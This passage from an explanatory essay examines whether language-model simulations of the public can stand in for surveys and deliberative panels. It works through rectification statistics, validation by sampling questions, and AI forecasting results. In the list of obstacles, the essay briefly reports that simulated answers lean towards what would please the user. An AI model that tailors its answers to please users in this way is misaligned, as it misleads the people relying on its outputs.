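The corrected estimate still has a margin of error, which depends on how much the individual differences vary. Counting "in favour" as 1 and "against" as 0, the difference is −1 for 26 people, +1 for 12 and 0 for the other 62. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.6. With a very large simulated sample, the standard error of the estimate is

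$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.06$$

or 6 points. If the government had ignored the simulation and simply used the 48%, the standard error would have been 5 points. In this example the simulation adds nothing, and the full correction makes the result less precise than an ordinary poll of the same 100 people.

### When the simulation improves on the poll

Let *y* be a person's real answer, *ŷ* the simulated one and *N* the size of the large simulated sample. The fully corrected estimate is more precise than the small poll only if

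$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-\hat{y})}{n} < \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{n}$$

When *N* is very large, the first term is negligible, and the condition holds only if the differences between real and simulated answers vary less than the real answers do. In the example, the differences have a variance of 0.36 and the real answers have a variance of 0.25, so the condition fails. If real and simulated answers have the same variance, the correlation between them must be above 0.5.

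Researchers can avoid a loss of precision by giving the simulation less weight. With a weight *λ* between 0 and 1, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = h + \lambda(m - m_n)$$

A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 gives the ordinary poll. If *ρ* is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers, the best weight lowers the variance of the estimate by a fraction of at most

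$$\frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}$$

In the example, *ρ* and the best weight are both about 0.26. The standard error falls from 5.0 to 4.8 points, the same improvement as asking seven more people.

If every simulated respondent gives the same answer, as happened on eight of the questions in the Singapore study, *m* equals *mₙ* and the corrected estimate is just the result of the small poll. Even a simulation that matches the public's average exactly can add nothing, because the gain depends on predicting which people differ from that average.

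Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, measured that ability in 12 behavioural experiments, using twins built from more than 500 answers per person. They correlated real and simulated answers among people in the same experimental condition. The median correlation was 0.028, and the highest was 0.26, which by the formula above can reduce variance by at most 6.7%. In an experiment on how framing affects choices, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, but the correlation was 0.003.

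Wang and colleagues also checked whether the twins could stand in for the last 10% of participants when a study falls short of its target. That requires a correlation of about 0.32, and the correlations in all 12 experiments were too low for it to work even once in 500 attempts. These predictions came from GPT-4.1-mini, which is no longer a strong model, and most of the experiments had little to do with the information in the twins' descriptions. But even when they used newer models on questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where party is directly relevant, the twins reduced variance by at most 6.9%.

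### What 100 answers achieved

Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification on their three questions, with 100 human answers to each. The table gives the average error, again as a percentage of the true average answer:

| Simulation | No correction | Full correction | Correction with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the person only | 56% | 11% | 4% |
| Description plus a persona based on earlier answers | 51% | 9% | 5% |
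| Training on other surveys | 86% | 19% | 3% |
| Training on earlier waves of the same survey | 35% | 7% | 3% |

About 100 human answers bring the error to within roughly 5%, however bad the simulation was. But the results improved as the simulation's weight fell. Its best weights averaged 0.3 on the standard of living, 0.15 on calories and 0.05 on the Supreme Court, so the final estimates mostly reflected the human answers.

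A plain poll of the same people would probably have done about as well. The true average on the standard of living question was 3.16. If the standard deviation of the answers was about 1.2, which is plausible for such a question, the average of 100 answers would have a standard error of 0.12, or nearly 4% of the true average.

Krsteski and colleagues also found that full correction reduced precision as much as losing 32 to 43% of the human sample, depending on the method. With the best weights, the simulation improved precision as much as adding 1 to 7% more people on average, and at most 14% on a single question.

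The party a person supports might have been a better predictor than the simulated answers, and the correction can use it because it works with any information available for everyone. On the Supreme Court question, party had a correlation of 0.51 with people's answers. By the formula above, using party could have helped as much as surveying up to 28% more people, compared with 2.6% more for the best simulation. Pollsters already use party to weight their samples, so a simulation has to add information that party doesn't provide.

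Correcting the average doesn't make the individual simulated answers right. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated answers about food to match the corrected average, the error fell in six of the seven groups they checked but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Zhang and Ma found that correcting for each personality question's average error did little to improve predictions of who would give which answer.

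### Whether asking 100 people is still a saving

Rectification has a statistical guarantee that the other remedies lack, but the guarantee requires asking people every new question. Using rectification therefore means accepting much of the argument against simulated publics, because the fourth premise of that argument is that nobody can tell whether an extrapolation has succeeded without asking people.

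Defenders can argue that a government could afford many more surveys if simulations made up for smaller human samples, since asking 100 people is far cheaper than asking several thousand. For 100 answers to match the precision of a 1,000-person poll, the correlation between real and simulated answers would have to be about 0.95. The correlation in the best experiment was 0.26, which would make 100 answers about as precise as 107 answers without a simulation. The government would save money mainly by accepting a margin of error of about 10 points instead of 3, which it could do without a simulation.

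The reply is stronger for questions that people answer repeatedly. The share of variation that Graham and colleagues report is the square of the correlation, so their 49% for officers with more than three past ratings implies that 100 new answers could be as informative as nearly 200. That is optimistic for a single survey, because some of the variation was between quarters, and only variation between people helps. For officers with no past ratings, the same calculation gives 111.

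Correcting a simulation by the error measured on one question can make its estimate on another question worse, because errors can differ in direction as well as size. Pew's simulation overstated approval of Trump by 12 points in April. Subtracting 12 points from the simulated 17% who accepted masked immigration officers would have given 5%, when the real share was 38%.

Needing new human answers for each question also undermines the original reason for simulating a public. Leike wanted to settle the millions of small questions about values that arise when people use chatbots. Asking 100 people about each of a million questions would require 100 million answers.

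### Correcting an estimate of a reflective view

A correction moves the simulation towards the kind of opinion the real people were asked for. If they answer an ordinary survey, the corrected result estimates present opinion, even if the simulated respondents had read a briefing and debated for hours. In the earlier invented example with a scandal, correcting with an ordinary poll would on average increase the error in estimating the reflective view from 5 points to 13.

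To estimate the reflective view, the government needs a random sample of people who have received the specified briefing and discussed the issue for the specified time. Their answers after deliberating replace the ordinary survey answers in the formula. The simulation then has to predict who will be in favour after deliberating, which is harder than predicting their present answers because their later answers also depend on what they hear. Neither Krsteski and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested rectification with people who had deliberated.

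A sample of 100 is also worth less when its members talk to one another, because people in the same group may move together. If *k* people deliberate in each group and *c* is the correlation between the final answers of two members of the same group, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1 + (k-1)c$$

With ten groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.45. The standard error rises from 5 points to 6, which is what the government would get from asking 69 people who had never met each other.

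Collecting these answers also costs far more than an ordinary poll, because a citizens' panel of only 100 members still has much of the cost of a larger one. A government that paid for these answers would already have the results of a small deliberative poll on whistleblowing in AI swarms, and the simulation could at most make them somewhat more precise.

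## Whether success on checkable questions justifies trust on the rest

A government that won't pay for a real panel on whistleblowing in AI swarms may still defend a simulation by arguing that it matched people on questions with known answers, so it will probably match them on a question whose answer isn't known. The fourth premise, that nobody can recognize a good extrapolation without asking people, is true only if this inference is too weak to rely on.

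### What a good record is evidence of

Past accuracy is good evidence about a new case when the new case differs little in anything that affects accuracy. A thermometer that agreed with others in a hundred rooms will probably be right in the next one for this reason, but questions can differ a great deal in ways that affect a language model's answers. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review studies that show a model matching people in one setting and then use its answers in place of human ones in related settings. They argue that even a close match in the first setting can't rule out systematic error in the new one.

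Memorization is one reason a model's accuracy on checkable questions may not carry over to new ones. Suppose researchers test a model on 50 questions, and its training data contain the human results for 40 of them. If the model is off by 2 points on those 40 and by 12 points on the other ten, its average error is 4 points. New questions resemble those ten, so the average understates the likely error on them by 8 points.

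Researchers can rarely check for this. The largest commercial models tend to imitate people best, but their makers usually publish the training cutoff and not the data. Researchers therefore need either models with public training data or questions that arose after the cutoff. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found only three tests on new data among 53 studies that compared simulated people with real ones. The models did well in two of them, the study of pandemic opinion and the test on 70 survey experiments described above. The third asked what people would pay for products they couldn't buy, such as toothpaste in unusual flavours, and the models did poorly even after training on answers about ordinary flavours.

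A model can also have a good record because of which cases it was tested on. If it finds an effect nearly everywhere, it will do very well on experiments that found effects in people. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Ziyan Cui and colleagues in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

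High accuracy on individual answers doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate if the errors are related to the traits under study. In a demonstration by Naoki Egami and colleagues, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

People tend to judge a model as they would judge a person. Someone who can explain what a metaphor is can normally spot one, but Hullman and colleagues point to models that can give the explanation and still fail to spot metaphors. An official who sees a model convincingly describe rural conservatives' views on gun control may expect it to understand their views on AI swarms equally well, which would be a reasonable expectation of a human observer.

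### A record made of questions people have answered

Researchers can check a simulation only on questions that people have answered, and pollsters mostly ask about matters that are already familiar. Unprecedented questions are therefore scarce in any record. Let *s* be their share of the checked questions, and let *e* stand for the average error on each kind. The average error over the whole record is

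$$E = (1-s)\,e_{\text{familiar}} + s\,e_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose 2% of the checked questions are new, and the method's error is 5 points on familiar questions and 30 on new ones. The average error is then 5.5 points, and a reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell that the method fails badly on new questions, which are the ones the government cares about.

A defender can reply that every question was new once, so we should judge simulations only on questions that were new to the model when it answered them, ideally with predictions registered in advance, as in Baltimore. This is a much better argument, but the record of such questions is short and the results vary widely. Simulations came close on Baltimore's neighbourhood shops but did badly on zoning and the war in Ukraine. The error to expect on AI swarms depends on which of these the question resembles. The zoning proposal seems closest,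 but we can't confirm that judgement from the record.

### What human answers can guarantee

Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which includes the rectification described above, but report only modest gains from it. In one study they cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. They think the gains are limited partly because of people themselves, and cite Converse on how few people hold coherent political views. No method can predict individual answers well if people answer the same question differently a month later.

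The guarantee also applies only to the population that supplied the human answers. Wang and colleagues used the errors found in one group to correct predictions about another, but noted that this requires additional assumptions about how similar the groups are. They didn't treat the corrected figures as verified for the second group. Corrections also don't transfer reliably between questions.

Researchers can, however, learn about unasked questions by sampling questions as pollsters sample people. They list every question they want answered, draw some at random and put those to real people. The model's average error on the drawn questions then estimates its average error on the whole list. Hullman and colleagues note that this works even if the model has memorized some answers, because memorized questions turn up in the sample as often as they do in the list.

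Leike's scheme could use this. Suppose a company has a million questions about how its chatbot should behave, and calls a simulated share a bad miss if it is more than ten points off. If a fraction *f* of the million are bad misses, the chance of finding none among 60 randomly drawn questions is

$$(1-f)^{60}$$

If 5% of questions were bad misses, the chance of finding none in 60 polls would be about 4.6%. So if the company runs 60 polls and finds no bad misses, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one question in twenty is a bad miss. At 1,000 people per poll, that takes 60,000 human answers, far fewer than asking people about every question would.

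This shows that the fourth premise is too strong. People have to answer only some questions of the same kind. Still, 5% of a million questions is 50,000, and the bad misses could include the most important ones. If the company wants reflective views, each of the 60 questions also needs people who have deliberated on it. And a government with a single question about AI swarms has no list to draw from. It could invent one, but it would again have to judge which questions are similar.

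### Three meanings of "cannot"

The conclusion that simulated publics cannot reveal reflective views could mean that today's systems are too inaccurate, that nobody can know how accurate they are without asking people, or that no system could ever reveal such views.

Supporting the claim about today's systems requires measuring how far their simulations are from people's reflective views. The errors in simulating two deliberative polls, the Shin-Kori poll and America in One Room, support the claim, but two polls are limited evidence. The claim also depends on how much error the government can tolerate. If 80% would be in favour, a simulation that is off by 10 points still identifies the majority. A better system could refute the claim within a year.

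The claim that nobody can know a simulation's accuracy without asking people holds only if no indirect evidence is good enough. For a long list of similar questions, checking a random sample of them against people's answers gives good evidence about the rest. The claim holds up well for a single unusual question. Agreement among several models would give the government only weak evidence when the models learn from much the same text and may share the same leaning. All six models in the KAIST study agreed on the wrong side of the Shin-Kori question.

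The claim that no system could ever do it is the hardest version of "cannot" to defend, and the argument doesn't need it. Defending it would require a reason why no method could obtain the necessary information. The example of the nurse comes close to providing one, but it shows only that opinions about nurses are insufficient, and other cases might supply what is missing. Another possible reason is that the result of a deliberation depends partly on chance, such as who sits in which room, but that limits real panels too. If two panels on the same question would typically differ by 6 points, a simulation that came within 6 points of a panel would be as good a guide to it as a second panel.

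### Why the obstacles may be temporary

Anthis and colleagues make the optimistic case in their 2025 paper. They identify five obstacles to simulating people:

- Simulated answers vary too little.
- They are systematically wrong about particular groups.
- They lean towards what would please the user.
- They can look human although the process behind them is unlike human thought.
- They may become inaccurate in unfamiliar settings.

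The paper calls all five tractable, partly because most studies have tried only a few of the available methods. Besides giving the model long interviews or training it further, researchers could ask it to predict people's behaviour as an outside expert would, instead of role-playing them. The paper expects progress on unfamiliar settings to come mainly from more capable models. Even if models only ever fill gaps between known cases, those cases could cover much more of human behaviour as training data grow.

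Models quickly got better at predicting the results of the 70 survey experiments. After an adjustment for sampling error, the correlation between predicted and real effects was −0.09 and 0.25 for two versions of GPT-3, 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Laypeople who made the same predictions reached 0.84, and experts did about as well as GPT-4 on the experiments for which their forecasts were available. Anthis and colleagues point out that nobody reported how the models did on the effects that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful. They think simulations are ready for pilot studies and exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm.

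Since then, models have become very good at forecasting events that happen after their training data end. On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest in which hundreds of entrants forecast world events over about four months. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner for a couple of thousand dollars, in what he estimates was less than 150 hours. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread.

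Other comparisons have produced results similar to the Cup's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best AI systems with ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by 0.26 points in summer 2026, a difference that could easily be chance.

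The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. But a model can't have memorized the answer to a question that has no answer yet, as Metaculus (2026) stresses about its own tests. These scores are therefore evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat their training data.

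### Events and considered opinions

Whether most Americans will support a rule in next month's survey is a question about a future event, like those in the Cup, so success at forecasting is relevant to predicting people's first answers. Forecasting systems search the news and estimate the result directly, while Pew's digital twins answered one by one without any news. Success at forecasting therefore also suggests that a government that wants to know how people would answer a survey about AI swarms might do better to use a forecasting system to estimate the percentage than to simulate the cashier from Arkansas and thousands of others.

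Reflective views are harder to forecast because few outcomes are available to learn from. Developers of forecasting systems can give a model the news from before a past event, have it predict what happened next, and adjust the system after comparing the prediction with the outcome. They can repeat this over thousands of events. Researchers have run far fewer deliberative polls, and many of the questions in a single poll share a briefing and participants, so they aren't independent examples.

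The larger difference is that a forecast of citizens' reflective view may never have an outcome to check it against. Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If citizens never meet, nobody can calculate this for forecasts of what they would conclude. Forecasters find out within months if they were wrong about the price of oil, but they and the government may never find out if they were wrong about citizens' considered view on AI swarms.

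A lottery could solve part of this problem. The government would publish 50 questions, collect forecasts of what a specified deliberative poll would conclude on each, and then hold the polls on three questions drawn at random. Since nobody knows in advance which forecasts will be tested, success on the three is fair but weak evidence about the other 47. If a tenth of the 50 forecasts were badly wrong, the draw would still miss all of them about 72% of the time.

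### How other predictors compare

An official who doesn't ask the public still needs an estimate from somewhere, such as a colleague's hunch. Nobody can verify a hunch about people's reflective views without asking them either, so the fourth premise counts against every substitute for a real panel. Simulations only need to be better than the alternatives at a similar cost, not certain to be right.

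Experts are the obvious alternative to simulated publics. They matched GPT-4 on the survey experiments, but those forecasts were about the effects of messages, so they don't show who would better estimate what share of the public would hold a view after deliberation. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes about a week, while one from an AI company costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. However, people recognize an expert's estimate as a guess, whereas a result of 62% among 10,000 simulated respondents looks like a survey finding, as readers of the Axios story on maternal health discovered.

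Old polls are a strong alternative to simulation when they exist. Earlier human answers were more accurate than the simulations of both Trump's approval and the Shin-Kori panel. On a new question, an official would have to use a poll on something similar, which worked badly in Baltimore.

A third option is to ask people what they think they would conclude after a weekend of briefing and discussion. The cashier knows her own values better than any model does, but she can't take account of arguments she hasn't heard. People may also underestimate how much they will change. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people, which found that people expected to change less over the next decade than people ten years older remembered changing over the last one. Faulty memory may explain some of that difference, and ten years of life differ greatly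 from a weekend of discussion. Still, it would be unwise to assume that people can predict the views they would reach after reflection.

Researchers could compare all these predictors at little extra cost whenever they hold a deliberative poll. Before the participants meet, the researchers would record a simulation's prediction, an AI forecast, the guesses of a few experts and the participants' own expectations, then score each against the final survey. The participants' first answers would serve as the baseline. Without such comparisons, nobody can say how well a simulated public compares with other cheap ways to estimate what people think after deliberating.

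### Predicting a decision and making one

Even if a simulation correctly predicts that 55% of a real panel would favour protecting AI whistleblowers, the public has not made that decision. Elections are still held when forecasters agree on who will win, because voters can surprise the forecasters and because the winner's authority comes from the vote. Similarly, a surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation must still ask for the patient's consent.

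When a patient is unconscious and can't answer, doctors ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that people chosen to speak for a patient predicted the patient's wishes correctly only 68% of the time. Doctors still use their answers, because the alternative is to ignore what the patient would want. Many decisions about chatbots are similar. A company will decide how its chatbot replies to a question about abortion whether or not anyone consults the public. A fairly good prediction of the public's considered view could improve that decision, though it wouldn't amount to a vote.

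Anthis and colleagues add that people who object in principle are usually objecting to replacing human participants completely, which Anthis and colleagues have not seen anyone in the field propose. Leike's simulated panels would come close to replacing them for small decisions.

However, the comparison with medicine depends on the patient being unable to answer. The public can answer, but asking takes time and money. Not asking is reasonable when a company has to choose one chatbot reply among millions, but it is hard to justify for a law on AI swarms that would bind people for years, because a citizens' panel would cost little compared with what is at stake.
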